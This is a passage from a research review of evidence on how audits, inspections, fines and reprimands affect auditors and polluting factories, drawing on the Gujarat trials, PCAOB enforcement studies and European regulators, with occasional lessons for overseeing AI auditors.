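About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 of the factories. A second trial was running at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues compared only factories outside it. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

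The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few control factories with extremely high readings also increased the estimated effect. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

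The dirtiest factories responded most because the regulator treated them most harshly. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of its actions at factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but under 10% at factories less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits therefore exposed the worst polluters to a serious threat and changed little for the rest. An honest AI auditor would similarly have little effect on a developer if no regulator or customer acted on the findings.

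Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They described these figures as far from definitive, partly because they counted only the equipment costs of reducing pollution.

### More frequent factory inspections

The second trial tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by sending its own inspectors more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send them. Compliance rose only slightly.

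Inspectors normally focused on the factories that the regulator expected to be dirtiest. Those factories might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, who were the only ones likely to face heavy penalties in Gujarat, so most of the extra visits carried little risk of a heavy penalty.

Duflo and colleagues then used the trial's results to model how the regulator chose which factories to inspect. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, because no group in the trial received extra targeted visits. The economists also concluded that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would therefore reduce emissions further.

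Random checks worked well on auditors but poorly on factories, partly because an auditor's habit of inventing numbers shows up at any client, so a random sample can expose it. A random factory visit reveals only that factory's emissions, which usually do not justify a heavy penalty. A regulator of AI auditors could reasonably run some random checks on every auditor and give extra attention to audits where a mistake would do the most harm.

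Studies of American factories suggest larger effects from inspections and fines. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that factories cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection, although they warn that some pollution may have moved into waste water or solids. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year, and that the effect was almost as strong on other factories as on the one fined. An additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection, and penalties without a fine had no detectable effect.

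These results support general deterrence, but neither American study assigned inspections or fines at random. Regulators tend to visit factories when they suspect a problem, and a factory that has had an unusually bad year may improve without any visit. Researchers can adjust for the differences they observe, but not for everything that influenced the regulator's decision.

### Laboratory experiments on penalties

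In a laboratory, researchers can change the penalty while holding almost everything else constant. They pay participants according to their choices in a simplified audit, so an auditor who puts in less effort earns more unless penalized.

Burton, Wilks and Zimbelman (2011), in *The impact of audit penalty distributions on the detection and frequency of fraudulent reporting*, tested whether rare, extreme penalties work better than predictable ones. Some participants played auditors, who decided how hard to look for fraud, and others played the people under audit, who could commit it. In one version, an auditor who missed a fraud faced a range of possible penalties, including a small chance of a very large one. In the other, the penalty for missing a fraud was always the average of that range. For example, an auditor might face a 95% chance of losing $1 and a 5% chance of losing $81, an expected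 loss of $5, or else a certain loss of $5.

The predictable penalty worked better, increasing auditors' effort and reducing fraud, according to *How Auditor Legal Liability Influences the Detection and Frequency of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a summary of the study for practitioners. This result contradicts the prediction that auditors who dislike risk respond most to severity, and it is evidence against Becker's policy of rare but enormous fines.

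People may give too little weight to a penalty that is hard to estimate. *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* proposes this explanation for behavior in a game where participants bid for audit work and then choose high or low effort. Auditors know exactly what extra effort costs but have to guess the cost of a future lawsuit. Focusing on the known cost takes less thought and time, but it can lead them to do too little work.

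Burton and colleagues changed the likelihood and size of penalties together to keep the average penalty constant. Their result therefore supports making penalties more likely rather than larger when a regulator must trade one for the other, but it cannot show how much effort would rise if the regulator doubled only the fine or only the chance of a sanction. Measuring those effects would take an experiment with at least four groups, combining low and high probabilities with small and large penalties.

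Participants also respond to being penalised. In the experiment reported in *Legal Penalties and Audit Quality* (King and Schwartz, 1999), some auditors increased their effort after a penalty and others reduced it. The changes were largest just after a penalty and shrank as more rounds passed without one. King and Schwartz had reasoned that an auditor who already knows the odds should not change strategy after a penalty, because it provides no new information. A regulator that looks only at average effort after a sanction could miss these responses, since the increases and decreases partly cancel out.

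King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, compared four legal regimes that combined two liability rules with two ways of calculating damages. Under strict liability, an auditor pays for the harm from a wrong report however careful the audit was. Under negligence, the auditor pays only if the audit fell below a required standard. Damages equalled either the investor's actual loss or an amount that did not depend on the size of the investment. The second method matters because investors who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their investment.

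The participants' choices mostly moved in the direction that economic theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. Under strict liability with compensation for actual losses, auditors predicted investors' decisions most accurately, yet were the least likely to choose the most profitable response. Misjudging investors therefore cannot explain all the auditors' mistakes, and King and Schwartz concluded that non-economic factors probably played a role. Regulators should be cautious about formulas for the exact fine needed to deter careless work.

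### How inspections divert an auditor's attention

An auditor with several clients can respond to inspections by moving effort from one audit to another. Bhaskar (2019), in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior*, modelled an experiment on PCAOB inspections, which are more likely to target audits of risky clients. The prospect of an inspection made participants work harder on those audits, but it also made them more anxious, and their decisions about lower-risk clients got worse.

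Auditors can also shift their attention within a single audit. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 experienced auditors to plan their work on a set of accounts, and varied how likely an inspection of a particular account seemed. They report evidence for their prediction that auditors would concentrate on what inspectors might examine and give less attention to the accounts most likely to contain errors.

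Observational research suggests the same. *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2024) links inspection risk to some improvements that could help investors, but also found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients that attract inspections. Auditors also neglected clients whom inspectors were unlikely to review, especially when short of staff. Similarly, if inspectors of AI audits concentrate on biological weapons, auditors may spend too little time on cyberattacks. Inspectors can reduce this risk by reserving some visits for randomly selected parts of an audit.

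### What experiments can and cannot establish

Regulators normally learn the true quality of work only where they inspect. Cason and Gangadharan point out that studies of real companies therefore lack reliable information about individual reporting and about compliance at uninspected companies. The Gujarat economists solved this by repeating measurements in both groups. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and few observational studies can use either method.

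The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and its effects could fade if auditors began bribing the people who checked them. Its measurements were also unusually easy to repeat, since a second team could take another sample of waste water with the same equipment. There is no equally simple way to test an AI auditor's judgement that a safeguard is adequate.

Laboratory experiments largely leave out reputation, because auditors in them cannot become known for honesty and charge more for it. This sometimes happens in real markets, and Duflo and colleagues cite related work that found some evidence of it even in Gujarat. They add that reputation may matter more where a few large firms dominate, although American experience suggests that even there, reports are not reliable without a regulator. Random assignment could weaken the rewards for a good reputation, because factories cannot seek out the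 best auditor. It also wastes effort if auditors need a long time to understand each client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years in complex fields.

Laboratory participants also risk a small sum of money, whereas a partner in an audit firm may risk a career. The threat of losing a career can strengthen deterrence, but it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes or hire lawyers. In most of these games, the penalty is automatic, with no appeal, settlement or delay. A rule that works well in the laboratory may therefore fail if every real case takes five years and ends in a reduced penalty.

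The experiments also do not test whether a government will keep enforcing the rules. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that Gujarat's regulator approved the changes under study and had its own members on the research team. Regulators elsewhere may be less willing to expose failures in their own system. Factory owners had also gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the results, but they lost.

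In August 2025 India's national government issued rules for a new class of registered environmental auditors. According to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), the rules assign auditors at random to keep them impartial. TaxTMI lists debarment, suspension and revocation among the penalties for misconduct. Under Gujarat's 1996 scheme, auditors could also lose their certificates, but this threat achieved little while nobody repeated their measurements. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, critics argue that the new rules leave gaps in transparency and the division of authority, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

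## What public sanctions did to the work of financial auditors

Regulators do not impose fines and bans at random, so researchers who study real sanctions have to estimate what auditors would have done without them. Phillip Lamoreaux, Michael Mowchan and Wei Zhang attempted this in *Does PCAOB Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?* (2023), which tests the PCAOB's claim that punishing one auditor deters others. According to Walker's *On Closer Inspection*, they collected every PCAOB enforcement action from 2005 to 2015 by hand and recorded the firm, the penalty and the location of each office. They then examined audits by auditors the PCAOB had not sanctioned, and counted an audit as low-quality if the client later restated its accounts.

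### Effects on other offices and competitors

The three researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose small audit firms in Denver missed errors in 10% of their clients' accounts before the PCAOB sanctioned a small Denver firm, and in 7% afterwards. If the rate at similar firms in other cities fell from 10% to 9%, the estimated effect of the sanction is a fall of 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanction. Researchers can check whether earlier trends match, but they cannot rule out that some other local event at the same time caused the difference.

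Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang found no general improvement in audit quality after enforcement actions. Small firms did better work after the PCAOB sanctioned another small firm in the same metropolitan area. Large firms did not react to sanctions against local competitors, but their offices improved after the PCAOB sanctioned another office of the same firm.

Only the small-firm result is clear evidence of general deterrence. If a large firm's Chicago office improves after an order against its Houston office, the reason may be that the head office responded to the order by imposing new checks everywhere. The small firms' only connection with the sanctioned firm was that they worked in the same city.

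To see how the news spread, the study examined the first time the PCAOB revoked a firm's registration in each local market. Other auditors responded more strongly if they worked close to the sanctioned firm, had similar clients, or were in a market where the press covered the case heavily. A nationwide improvement in auditing would not produce this pattern. But revocation also forces the firm's clients to find a new auditor. If nearby firms accept the safest of these clients and refuse the rest, their average results can improve without any extra work.

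PCAOB sanctions were fairly mild during the years of the study. The PCAOB began imposing record fines in 2022. Brattle's *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026) records a substantial fall in enforcement against auditors in 2025.

A doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *The Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Sanctions* (2025), compares PCAOB sanctions on partners, the senior auditors who lead audits, with sanctions on whole offices at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Sanctions on partners had more effect within their own office, where colleagues knew them. Sanctions on an office led to wider improvements at the firm's other offices because, according to the thesis, they suggested a systemic problem. However, the two types of sanction probably follow different types of misconduct. Other offices have little to correct when one partner forges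 a signature, but they may all use the same faulty testing procedure.

### Orders against the largest firms

In December 2007 the PCAOB issued its first disciplinary order against a Big Four firm, Deloitte. *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2015) compared Deloitte with the other three firms over the following three years. Deloitte became less able to keep clients and attract new ones, and its audit fees grew more slowly. But the study found little or no evidence that the quality of Deloitte's audits differed from its competitors' before or after the order.

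If Deloitte's audits were no worse than its competitors' to begin with, the order had little to correct. The order may also have frightened all four firms into working harder. A comparison between them would not show this, because it subtracts any improvement they share.

Investors seem to have taken the order seriously at first. Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2012), in *Should PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Be Made Public?*, summarise their earlier finding that the share prices of Deloitte's clients fell when the news came out. They infer that investors had lost some confidence in the clients' accounts. Muriel (2013), in *Investor and client responses to the first PCAOB sanction*, tested this by measuring how strongly share prices respond to companies' reported earnings. Investors who distrust a company's accounts should react less to its earnings, but Muriel found no strong evidence of such a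 change.

Muriel also found that, in industries that face many lawsuits, the odds of a US client dismissing Deloitte after the sanction were 180% higher than the odds of a client dismissing another large auditor. Among US clients that had kept the same auditor for more than three years, the odds were 107% higher. If 5% of clients normally dismissed their auditor, these increases would raise the rate to about 13% and 10%. Companies that expect lawsuits have the most to lose from an auditor with a damaged reputation, so their departures don't necessarily mean that Deloitte's audits had become worse.

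Boone, Khurana and Raman studied two later censures, of EY in February 2012 and Deloitte in October 2013, in *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (2018). They again found little or no change in audit quality, but this time investors and clients did not react negatively. They suggest that investors and clients had learned from the first case that a censure reveals little about a large firm's overall quality, because the faults behind it were isolated.

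One of their measures of audit quality was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it has received, and they depend partly on managers' estimates. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth, equipment and profit. A large gap between predicted and actual accruals may mean that managers manipulated the accounts and the auditor allowed it.

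After Deloitte's second censure, this gap rose by 0.7% of assets at its clients relative to KPMG's. The reported t-statistic of 1.55 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly -0.2% to 1.6%. This interval rules out a large improvement on this measure but does not show that quality stayed the same.

KPMG was also an imperfect comparison. The PCAOB had not censured it, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against it in January 2014, three months after Deloitte's second censure. If that action improved KPMG's work, the comparison would hide a similar improvement at Deloitte. The researchers reached generally the same conclusions when they compared Deloitte with PwC instead or used no comparison group.

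The largest fine in the three cases was $2 million. A Big Four firm earned at least $20 billion a year in the United States, so this was less than one hour's revenue. The researchers conclude that such a censure can punish a firm only by damaging its reputation, so it has almost no effect once clients and investors stop reacting.

Publicly sanctioning an auditor can even help its clients. After the PCAOB censured EY's Indonesian firm, the share prices of the firm's clients rose relative to those of other companies, according to BINUS University's *PCAOB Sanction and Client Stock Market Reactions*. Investors may have expected the sanction to improve the firm's audits.

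### Exam cheating

Several regulators have punished audit firms whose staff shared answers on training tests and professional ethics exams. Guo used eight of these cases to study what happens when a firm is punished for dishonesty that does not directly involve an audit. The penalties varied widely; the SEC fined KPMG's US firm $50 million, and the PCAOB fined KPMG's UK firm $2 million.

Guo measured how often auditors issued adverse internal control opinions. An auditor issues one when it finds a material weakness in the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. The sample had 37,050 annual observations of 5,243 companies listed in the United States from 2004 to 2023. Auditors issued adverse opinions in 6.9% of these observations.

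After enforcement, the sanctioned firms issued more adverse opinions. Guo describes the effect as a 2.4% increase in the odds, which would raise the rate only from 6.9% to about 7.1%. The figure more likely means an increase of 2.4 percentage points, or about a third of the usual rate. The statistical model appears to measure changes in percentage points, and a change as small as 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance in this sample.

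An auditor could issue more adverse opinions out of caution, without looking any harder for problems. Guo tested for this by checking whether the companies later restated their accounts. After enforcement, companies that received adverse opinions from the sanctioned firms were more likely to restate, while those that received clean opinions were not. This suggests the auditors had found real weaknesses. The main result also held when Guo excluded companies that had changed auditors.

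The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of companies. Guo accounted for the relation between observations of the same company, but enforcement affected whole audit firms. If one firm changed its training after a sanction, its opinions on hundreds of clients could change together. The study has only eight enforcement cases, so its true margin of error may be much wider than reported. Eight cases are also too few to tell whether a $50 million fine improved audits more than a $2 million one.

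Guo found improvements at other audit firms in the same country, but not at foreign firms in the same international network. KPMG's national firms, for example, share a name but are legally separate, so a fine on one may not threaten another. After KPMG's UK firm was punished, Deloitte and EY in the UK began describing how they prevent exam cheating in their public reports. This shows that they noticed the case, but it is weak evidence that they changed their behaviour.

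### The careers of sanctioned auditors

Sanctions on individuals often cost less than an outsider might expect. Researchers at Temple University and the University of Michigan followed 465 auditors whom the SEC or PCAOB had punished between 2003 and 2019. Ho, in *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?*, reports these results:

| Outcome | SEC cases | PCAOB cases |
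|---|---|---|
| Still at the same Big Four firm after a year | 26% | 28% |
| Still at the same smaller firm after a year | 38% | 47% |
| Suspended for two years or less | 34% | 56% |
| Suspended permanently | 20% | 18% |
| Fined | about one-third | about half |

Fines typically ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, or about 7% to 8% of a partner's annual income. Within a year, 65% of auditors who left Big Four firms and 78% of those who left smaller firms had new jobs, and most of the others were around retirement age. Many who left the Big Four took senior or mid-level finance jobs at private companies, where a ban on auditing listed companies matters less.

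The researchers contrast these figures with earlier evidence that 95% of corporate executives lost their jobs after similar SEC actions. But about three-quarters of the sanctioned Big Four auditors also left their firms within a year. Estimating how many departures the sanctions caused would require knowing how many similar auditors leave in an ordinary year. Auditors who quickly found work may still have lost income and status, which employment figures do not measure.

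Auditors were more likely to leave their firms if the regulator suspended them, but there was no strong evidence that they were more likely to leave after longer suspensions. Firms may care more about whether an auditor can work at all than about how long the ban lasts. They may also keep partners who bring in enough business to outweigh the damage to the firm's reputation.

Audit firms also discipline partners when there is no public sanction. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when the public did not know which partner had led each US audit. After a client restated its accounts, the audit firm became more likely to replace the partner on that client and on the partner's other clients. Most of those other clients may not have known about the partner's link to the restatement, in which case they could not have demanded the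 change because of it. Some of the career damage that follows a regulator's sanction might therefore have happened without it.

### Heavier and lighter penalties in Europe

Spain provides one of the few direct comparisons between large and small penalties. *External investigations and disciplinary sanctions against auditors* (De Fuentes, Illueca and Pucheta-Martinez, 2015) examined accounts from 1995 to 2007, mostly of private companies. Spain's regulator investigated individual audits and could fine or suspend both the audit firm and the partner responsible.

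The researchers looked for companies that used unusual, one-off items to turn a loss into a reported profit. The practice became less common among clients of sanctioned auditors after an investigation began, but only where the eventual fine was small. Abnormal accruals, the other measure, showed no significant change, and the researchers describe their conclusions as not robust.

This result does not show that small fines work better than large ones. Regulators give larger fines for worse misconduct, and auditors who commit it may be harder to reform. The test of improvement also included only clients of sanctioned auditors, so it cannot separate the effect of sanctions from changes that affected all auditors. One such change came in the middle of the study period, when a 2002 Spanish law strengthened the rules on auditor independence.

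The timing suggests the investigation itself may have mattered more than the size of the fine. Spanish auditors usually learned of an investigation 15 days before it began, but the investigation could take 18 months and an appeal another six months. De Fuentes and colleagues measured changes from the start of the investigation, so auditors could have improved long before they knew the penalty.

Sweden's regulator increased its sanctions concerning going-concern opinions, which are auditors' warnings that a company may soon fail. It issued one such sanction from 2004 to 2008 and 37 from 2009 to 2013, while the total number of sanctions stayed roughly constant. The regulator could reprimand or warn auditors or withdraw their licences, but it imposed no fines until 2016.

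Swedish auditors then issued more going-concern opinions, both to companies that went bankrupt and to companies that survived, so they missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms. Even so, a going-concern opinion predicted bankruptcy more strongly than before. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more cautious even without the new sanctions.

Other Swedish evidence showed no such caution among the auditors who had been punished. They did not lose a measurable number of clients either, though those at Big Four firms earned less after a sanction. More frequent sanctions may therefore have influenced the profession as a whole more than they changed the people who received them. In China, auditors punished for missing fraud between 1996 and 2007 did become more cautious afterwards, but only when reporting on risky clients.

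### Inspections without punishment

Evidence that inspections improve audits is more consistent than evidence about sanctions. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most studies find better audits after inspections, although it is less clear how inspections achieve this. Most inspections do not lead to a fine or suspension, so these studies help show what a regulator can achieve by checking auditors' work more often.

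The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments did not let it inspect auditors in their countries. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared those auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, reported more material weaknesses and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

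The governments that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced company law. This is less of a concern because Lamoreaux found the same benefit in countries with and without their own audit regulator. More going-concern opinions do not always mean better audits, as Sweden's false alarms show, but the results for earnings manipulation and material weaknesses also suggested better audits.

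Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States. The companies' auditors had registered with the PCAOB because they had other clients with US listings. Audits of the companies without a US listing improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Auditors who only wanted to impress PCAOB inspectors would have had little reason to improve this work, so the inspections probably changed their general methods.

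*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) used the same measure as Guo. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine audits of internal controls more closely. Audit firms where inspectors found more deficiencies later charged higher fees and issued more adverse opinions, including to companies whose accounts were misstated at the time. Guo found much the same pattern after exam-cheating sanctions. An inspection report can thus produce the kind of improvement that followed those fines, though the two studies do not show which worked better or cost less.

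Inspections can also affect companies' access to outside finance. Shroff (2020) found that when a foreign auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside finance worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5%. The effect was larger in countries where no regulator inspected auditors. These results suggest that lenders and investors valued the information, but they do not directly show that the audits improved.

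None of these studies isolates the effect of inspection frequency. Lamoreaux compared auditors open to inspection with auditors protected from it, and DeFond and Lennox studied what inspectors found, but neither compared two inspections a year with one. Liu and Matsuno explain that the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Comparing those groups would not isolate the effect of frequency either, because firms with more clients also differ in staff, resources and reputation.

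Inspections raise the chance of punishment, but they can also teach an honest auditor how to improve, because inspectors identify specific faults. The PCAOB can impose severe penalties on firms that do not respond, and its inspections might achieve less if auditors knew it would never do so. The studies support frequent checks backed by possible sanctions, but they do not show that checks would work without the threat of sanctions.

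In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said that many of the deficiencies inspectors report reflect differences in professional judgement. The PCAOB replies that it reports a deficiency only when an auditor has gathered too little evidence. Both could be right in different cases, since an inspector and an auditor may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

In Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia suggests that passing an inspection may also lead auditors to relax, because the PCAOB is less likely to examine the same client's audit the next year. Repeating some inspections at random would limit this effect.

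### Sanctioned firms are not typical

Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC was significantly less likely to name a large audit firm as a defendant. This may be because large firms do better audits or because regulators find them harder to pursue. In either case, results from a study of mostly small sanctioned firms could poorly predict how a large one would respond.

An audit office may improve after an unusually bad year without any intervention. An office with 20 clients and a constant 5% chance of missing an error in each client's accounts will miss one error a year on average, but three or more in about 8% of years. If the regulator sanctions the office after such a year, it has a 92% chance of missing fewer than three errors the next year, even if the sanction has no effect. Comparing it with unsanctioned offices helps isolate the sanction's effect only if those offices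 had similarly bad years.

Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang largely avoided this problem by studying offices and firms that the PCAOB had not sanctioned. Their approach is weaker if the PCAOB was also inspecting those auditors more closely. More inspections in one city could lead to a sanction on one firm and improve the work of the others, even if the sanction itself had no effect on them.

### Clients who leave

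A sanctioned auditor's results can improve because its clients change. For example, an auditor might have 80 safe clients, 5% of whose accounts contain missed errors, and 20 risky clients, for whom the rate is 20%. Its overall rate is 8%. If half the risky clients leave, the rate falls to about 6.7%, even though the auditor works as before. Those clients move to another auditor and still have the same problems, so the public gains nothing.

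Evidence on how often clients leave after a critical inspection report is mixed. DeFond and Lennox cite research that found little evidence of US companies changing auditor after such a report. Compliance Week describes a study of audit firms with fewer than 100 listed clients, which found that firms were more likely to lose clients if their inspection reports listed deficiencies. Only 12% of the departing clients moved to another auditor whose report listed deficiencies. Small audit firms may lose more clients because their clients have less information about them from other sources.

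Researchers can exclude companies that changed auditor, as Guo did, but this removes real effects of the sanction along with the misleading ones. The recorded reasons for a change are also unreliable. Boone and colleagues note that an auditor who wants to drop a client can raise the fee until the client leaves, rather than resign, which might put off new clients. The public record would then list a dismissal, even though the auditor wanted the change.

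Whole firms can also disappear from the data. Boone and colleagues cite research suggesting that the threat of PCAOB inspections drove nearly half of small US auditors out of the market for auditing listed companies. Part of any rise in average quality may therefore come from these firms leaving, and a regulator cannot expect every new rule to produce the same gain once the weakest firms have gone.

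### Errors that nobody finds

Many of these studies depend on restatements, which are rare. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Audit Quality* that serious restatements in the United States have been relatively rare since 2007, below a common 5% benchmark. The PCAOB's chair, by contrast, called a 46% deficiency rate in inspections unacceptably high. Both figures can be accurate because, as Aobdia points out, inspectors may fault an auditor's work even when the client's accounts contain no error.

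Modest improvements in audit quality are hard to detect when serious errors are rare. If the rate of serious errors fell from 5% to 4%, a simple study would need about 6,700 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A fall from 5% to 2.5% would require about 900 in each group. A sanction on a small firm could therefore prevent a substantial share of its errors without producing clear evidence in the restatement data.

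Sanctions can also change the share of errors that are discovered. If the share of accounts with errors fell from 10% to 8% after a sanction, but the share of errors discovered rose from 30% to 45%, restatements would rise from 3% to 3.6% and the sanction would appear to have made audits worse. Restatements can fall without any improvement in audits if auditors become afraid to admit past mistakes. Re-performing a random sample of audits before and after a regulator changes its penalties would reduce this uncertainty.

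## What settlements, reprimands and private warnings achieve

Most auditors who get into trouble with a regulator settle, accept a reprimand or correct their faults in private, without ever facing a hearing. Regulators can use these measures more often because they take less time than a contested case, but auditors usually have less to fear from each one.

### Settlements

A settlement gives the regulator a quicker result in exchange for a lighter sanction. The lighter sanction weakens deterrence unless the regulator uses the time it saves to sanction more auditors. If settlements cut the average penalty by 30%, the probability of a sanction must rise by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) to keep the expected penalty the same. A regulator that used to sanction seven auditors a year would have to sanction ten.

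A settled case can still end an auditor's career. Dharmasiri and colleagues recorded every sanction in the settled PCAOB orders they studied. The orders covered 209 firms and 241 individuals, most of whom received several sanctions at once:

| Sanction | Firms | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Censure | 87.6% | 81.3% |
| Loss of registration (firms) or suspension (individuals) | 50.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine | 69.4% | 25.3% |
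| Required changes to policies | 29.2% | none |
| Limits on activities | 5.3% | 11.2% |
| Required training | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The median fine was $10,000 for both firms and individuals, and three-quarters of the fined firms paid $20,000 or less. A few very large fines, including one of $8 million on Deloitte's Brazilian firm, raised the average for firms to about 15 times the median.

To study what made sanctions heavier, Dharmasiri and colleagues gave each case a severity score. Suspension or loss of registration counted for four points, a fine or a limit on activities for three, a censure for two, and training or a similar requirement for one. A firm that lost its registration and received a censure scored six, close to the average. Firms scored about 1.2 points higher if they had broken auditing standards, 1.0 higher if they had acted recklessly and 0.8 higher if they had compromised their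 independence. Individuals scored higher for recklessness and lack of integrity. Individuals who tampered with audit evidence did not score measurably higher, although they paid larger fines when the PCAOB fined them.

Big Four firms scored 0.7 points lower than other firms, even though the PCAOB fined every Big Four firm in the sample and fined them more heavily. The PCAOB may be reluctant to close a firm that audits hundreds of companies, or the large firms' misconduct may have been less serious. The study classifies misconduct by type but not by seriousness, and its model explains only 16% of the variation in firms' scores. It also leaves out contested cases and does not measure later audits, so it cannot show whether settling weakened deterrence.

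Settlements still require an expensive investigation. Hollingsworth and Irving found in *A Review of the PCAOB's Enforcement Program* that spending on the programme grew from $5 million in 2005 to $22 million in 2017. The PCAOB settled 54 cases in 2017, about one for every $400,000 spent, although some of the money went on contested cases and investigations that led nowhere. Settlements can also be slow. The PCAOB inspected Deloitte's Brazilian firm in 2012 and did not issue its order until 2016.

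### Settling without an admission

Auditors bargain over what they admit as well as what they pay. In a typical PCAOB settlement, the auditor neither admits nor denies the findings. If the regulator insisted on an admission, an auditor who expects a large lawsuit might refuse to settle, and the regulator would then have to spend years proving its case. Critics object that the public never learns whether the auditor broke the rules. In 2011 the US judge Jed Rakoff rejected a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup partly for this reason, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2014.

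Avoiding an admission of fault may protect auditors from lawsuits less than they hope. Christensen, Lundstrom and Newton found that small audit firms tended to face more lawsuits after inspection reports listed deficiencies in their work, and the link was strongest when something had already gone wrong at a client, such as a bankruptcy or a restatement. An inspection report is not an admission by the auditor, so a public finding of fault can apparently help plaintiffs even if the auditor admits nothing.

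Some openness may even help an auditor in court. In mock trials that Cornell, Eining and Warne describe, jurors found an auditor negligent about half as often when the auditor apologised or personally justified the decisions in question. However, it is easier to apologise for what happened to investors than to admit having broken professional standards.

### Reprimands and warnings

Researchers struggle to measure the effect of a reprimand because regulators rarely use one alone. At most eight of the 209 firms in the PCAOB's settled orders received only a censure. If a firm's work improves after a censure, a fine and new training, researchers can't tell how much the censure contributed.

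Sweden offers a better test because its sanctions did not include fines before 2016. Between 2004 and 2013 the regulator issued 522 reprimands, warnings and licence withdrawals, affecting about 13% of certified auditors. *Is the Public Oversight of Auditors Effective?* (Sundgren and Svanström, 2017) found that the punished auditors did not measurably lose clients or become more cautious, and concluded that sanctions had relatively limited consequences for auditors of private companies.

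Yet the regulator's later sanctions over going-concern opinions made Swedish auditors as a group more cautious. Only two of those 37 sanctions were reprimands, so auditors had reason to think the regulator took the fault seriously. The change was larger at Big Four firms than at small ones. The larger firms held meetings to discuss disciplinary cases and tighten their procedures, which may explain how a warning to one auditor affected many others. An auditor who works alone has no employer to cut their pay or change their methods, and the owners of a small private company may never hear of a warning.

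### Fines and formal notices at paper mills

Environmental regulators in the United States can send a polluting factory a formal notice or order without fining it, much as an audit regulator can reprimand a firm. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, compared fines with these formal actions at 217 large pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their own water pollution every month, so Shimshack and Ward could count violations even where no inspector had visited. They counted 423 violations between 1988 and 1996, along with 24 fines and 44 formal actions without a fine.

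Violations across the state were about 64% lower in the first year after a fine and 27% lower in the second. The economists attribute the drop to the regulator's reputation, because mills that saw a neighbouring mill fined had reason to expect the same.

The study detected no effect from formal actions without a fine, and its statewide estimate is precise enough to rule out a large benefit. At the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, one formal action would deter violations only about 6% as strongly as a fine, on the statistical model's scale. However, regulators may have sent notices when they saw compliance getting worse, which would hide some of the benefit.

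The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by roughly 7%. This estimate is rough because it depends on the formula the economists chose. The average fine was $48,000 and the smallest was $500, which suggests that even modest fines can reduce violations when notices don't.

One possible reason is that the notices were not a credible threat. Regulators imposed only one fine for every 18 violations, so a mill that received a notice had little reason to expect a fine next. The fines they did impose came fairly quickly, on average a little more than five months after the violation. Audit regulators usually take years, so their fines may deter less.

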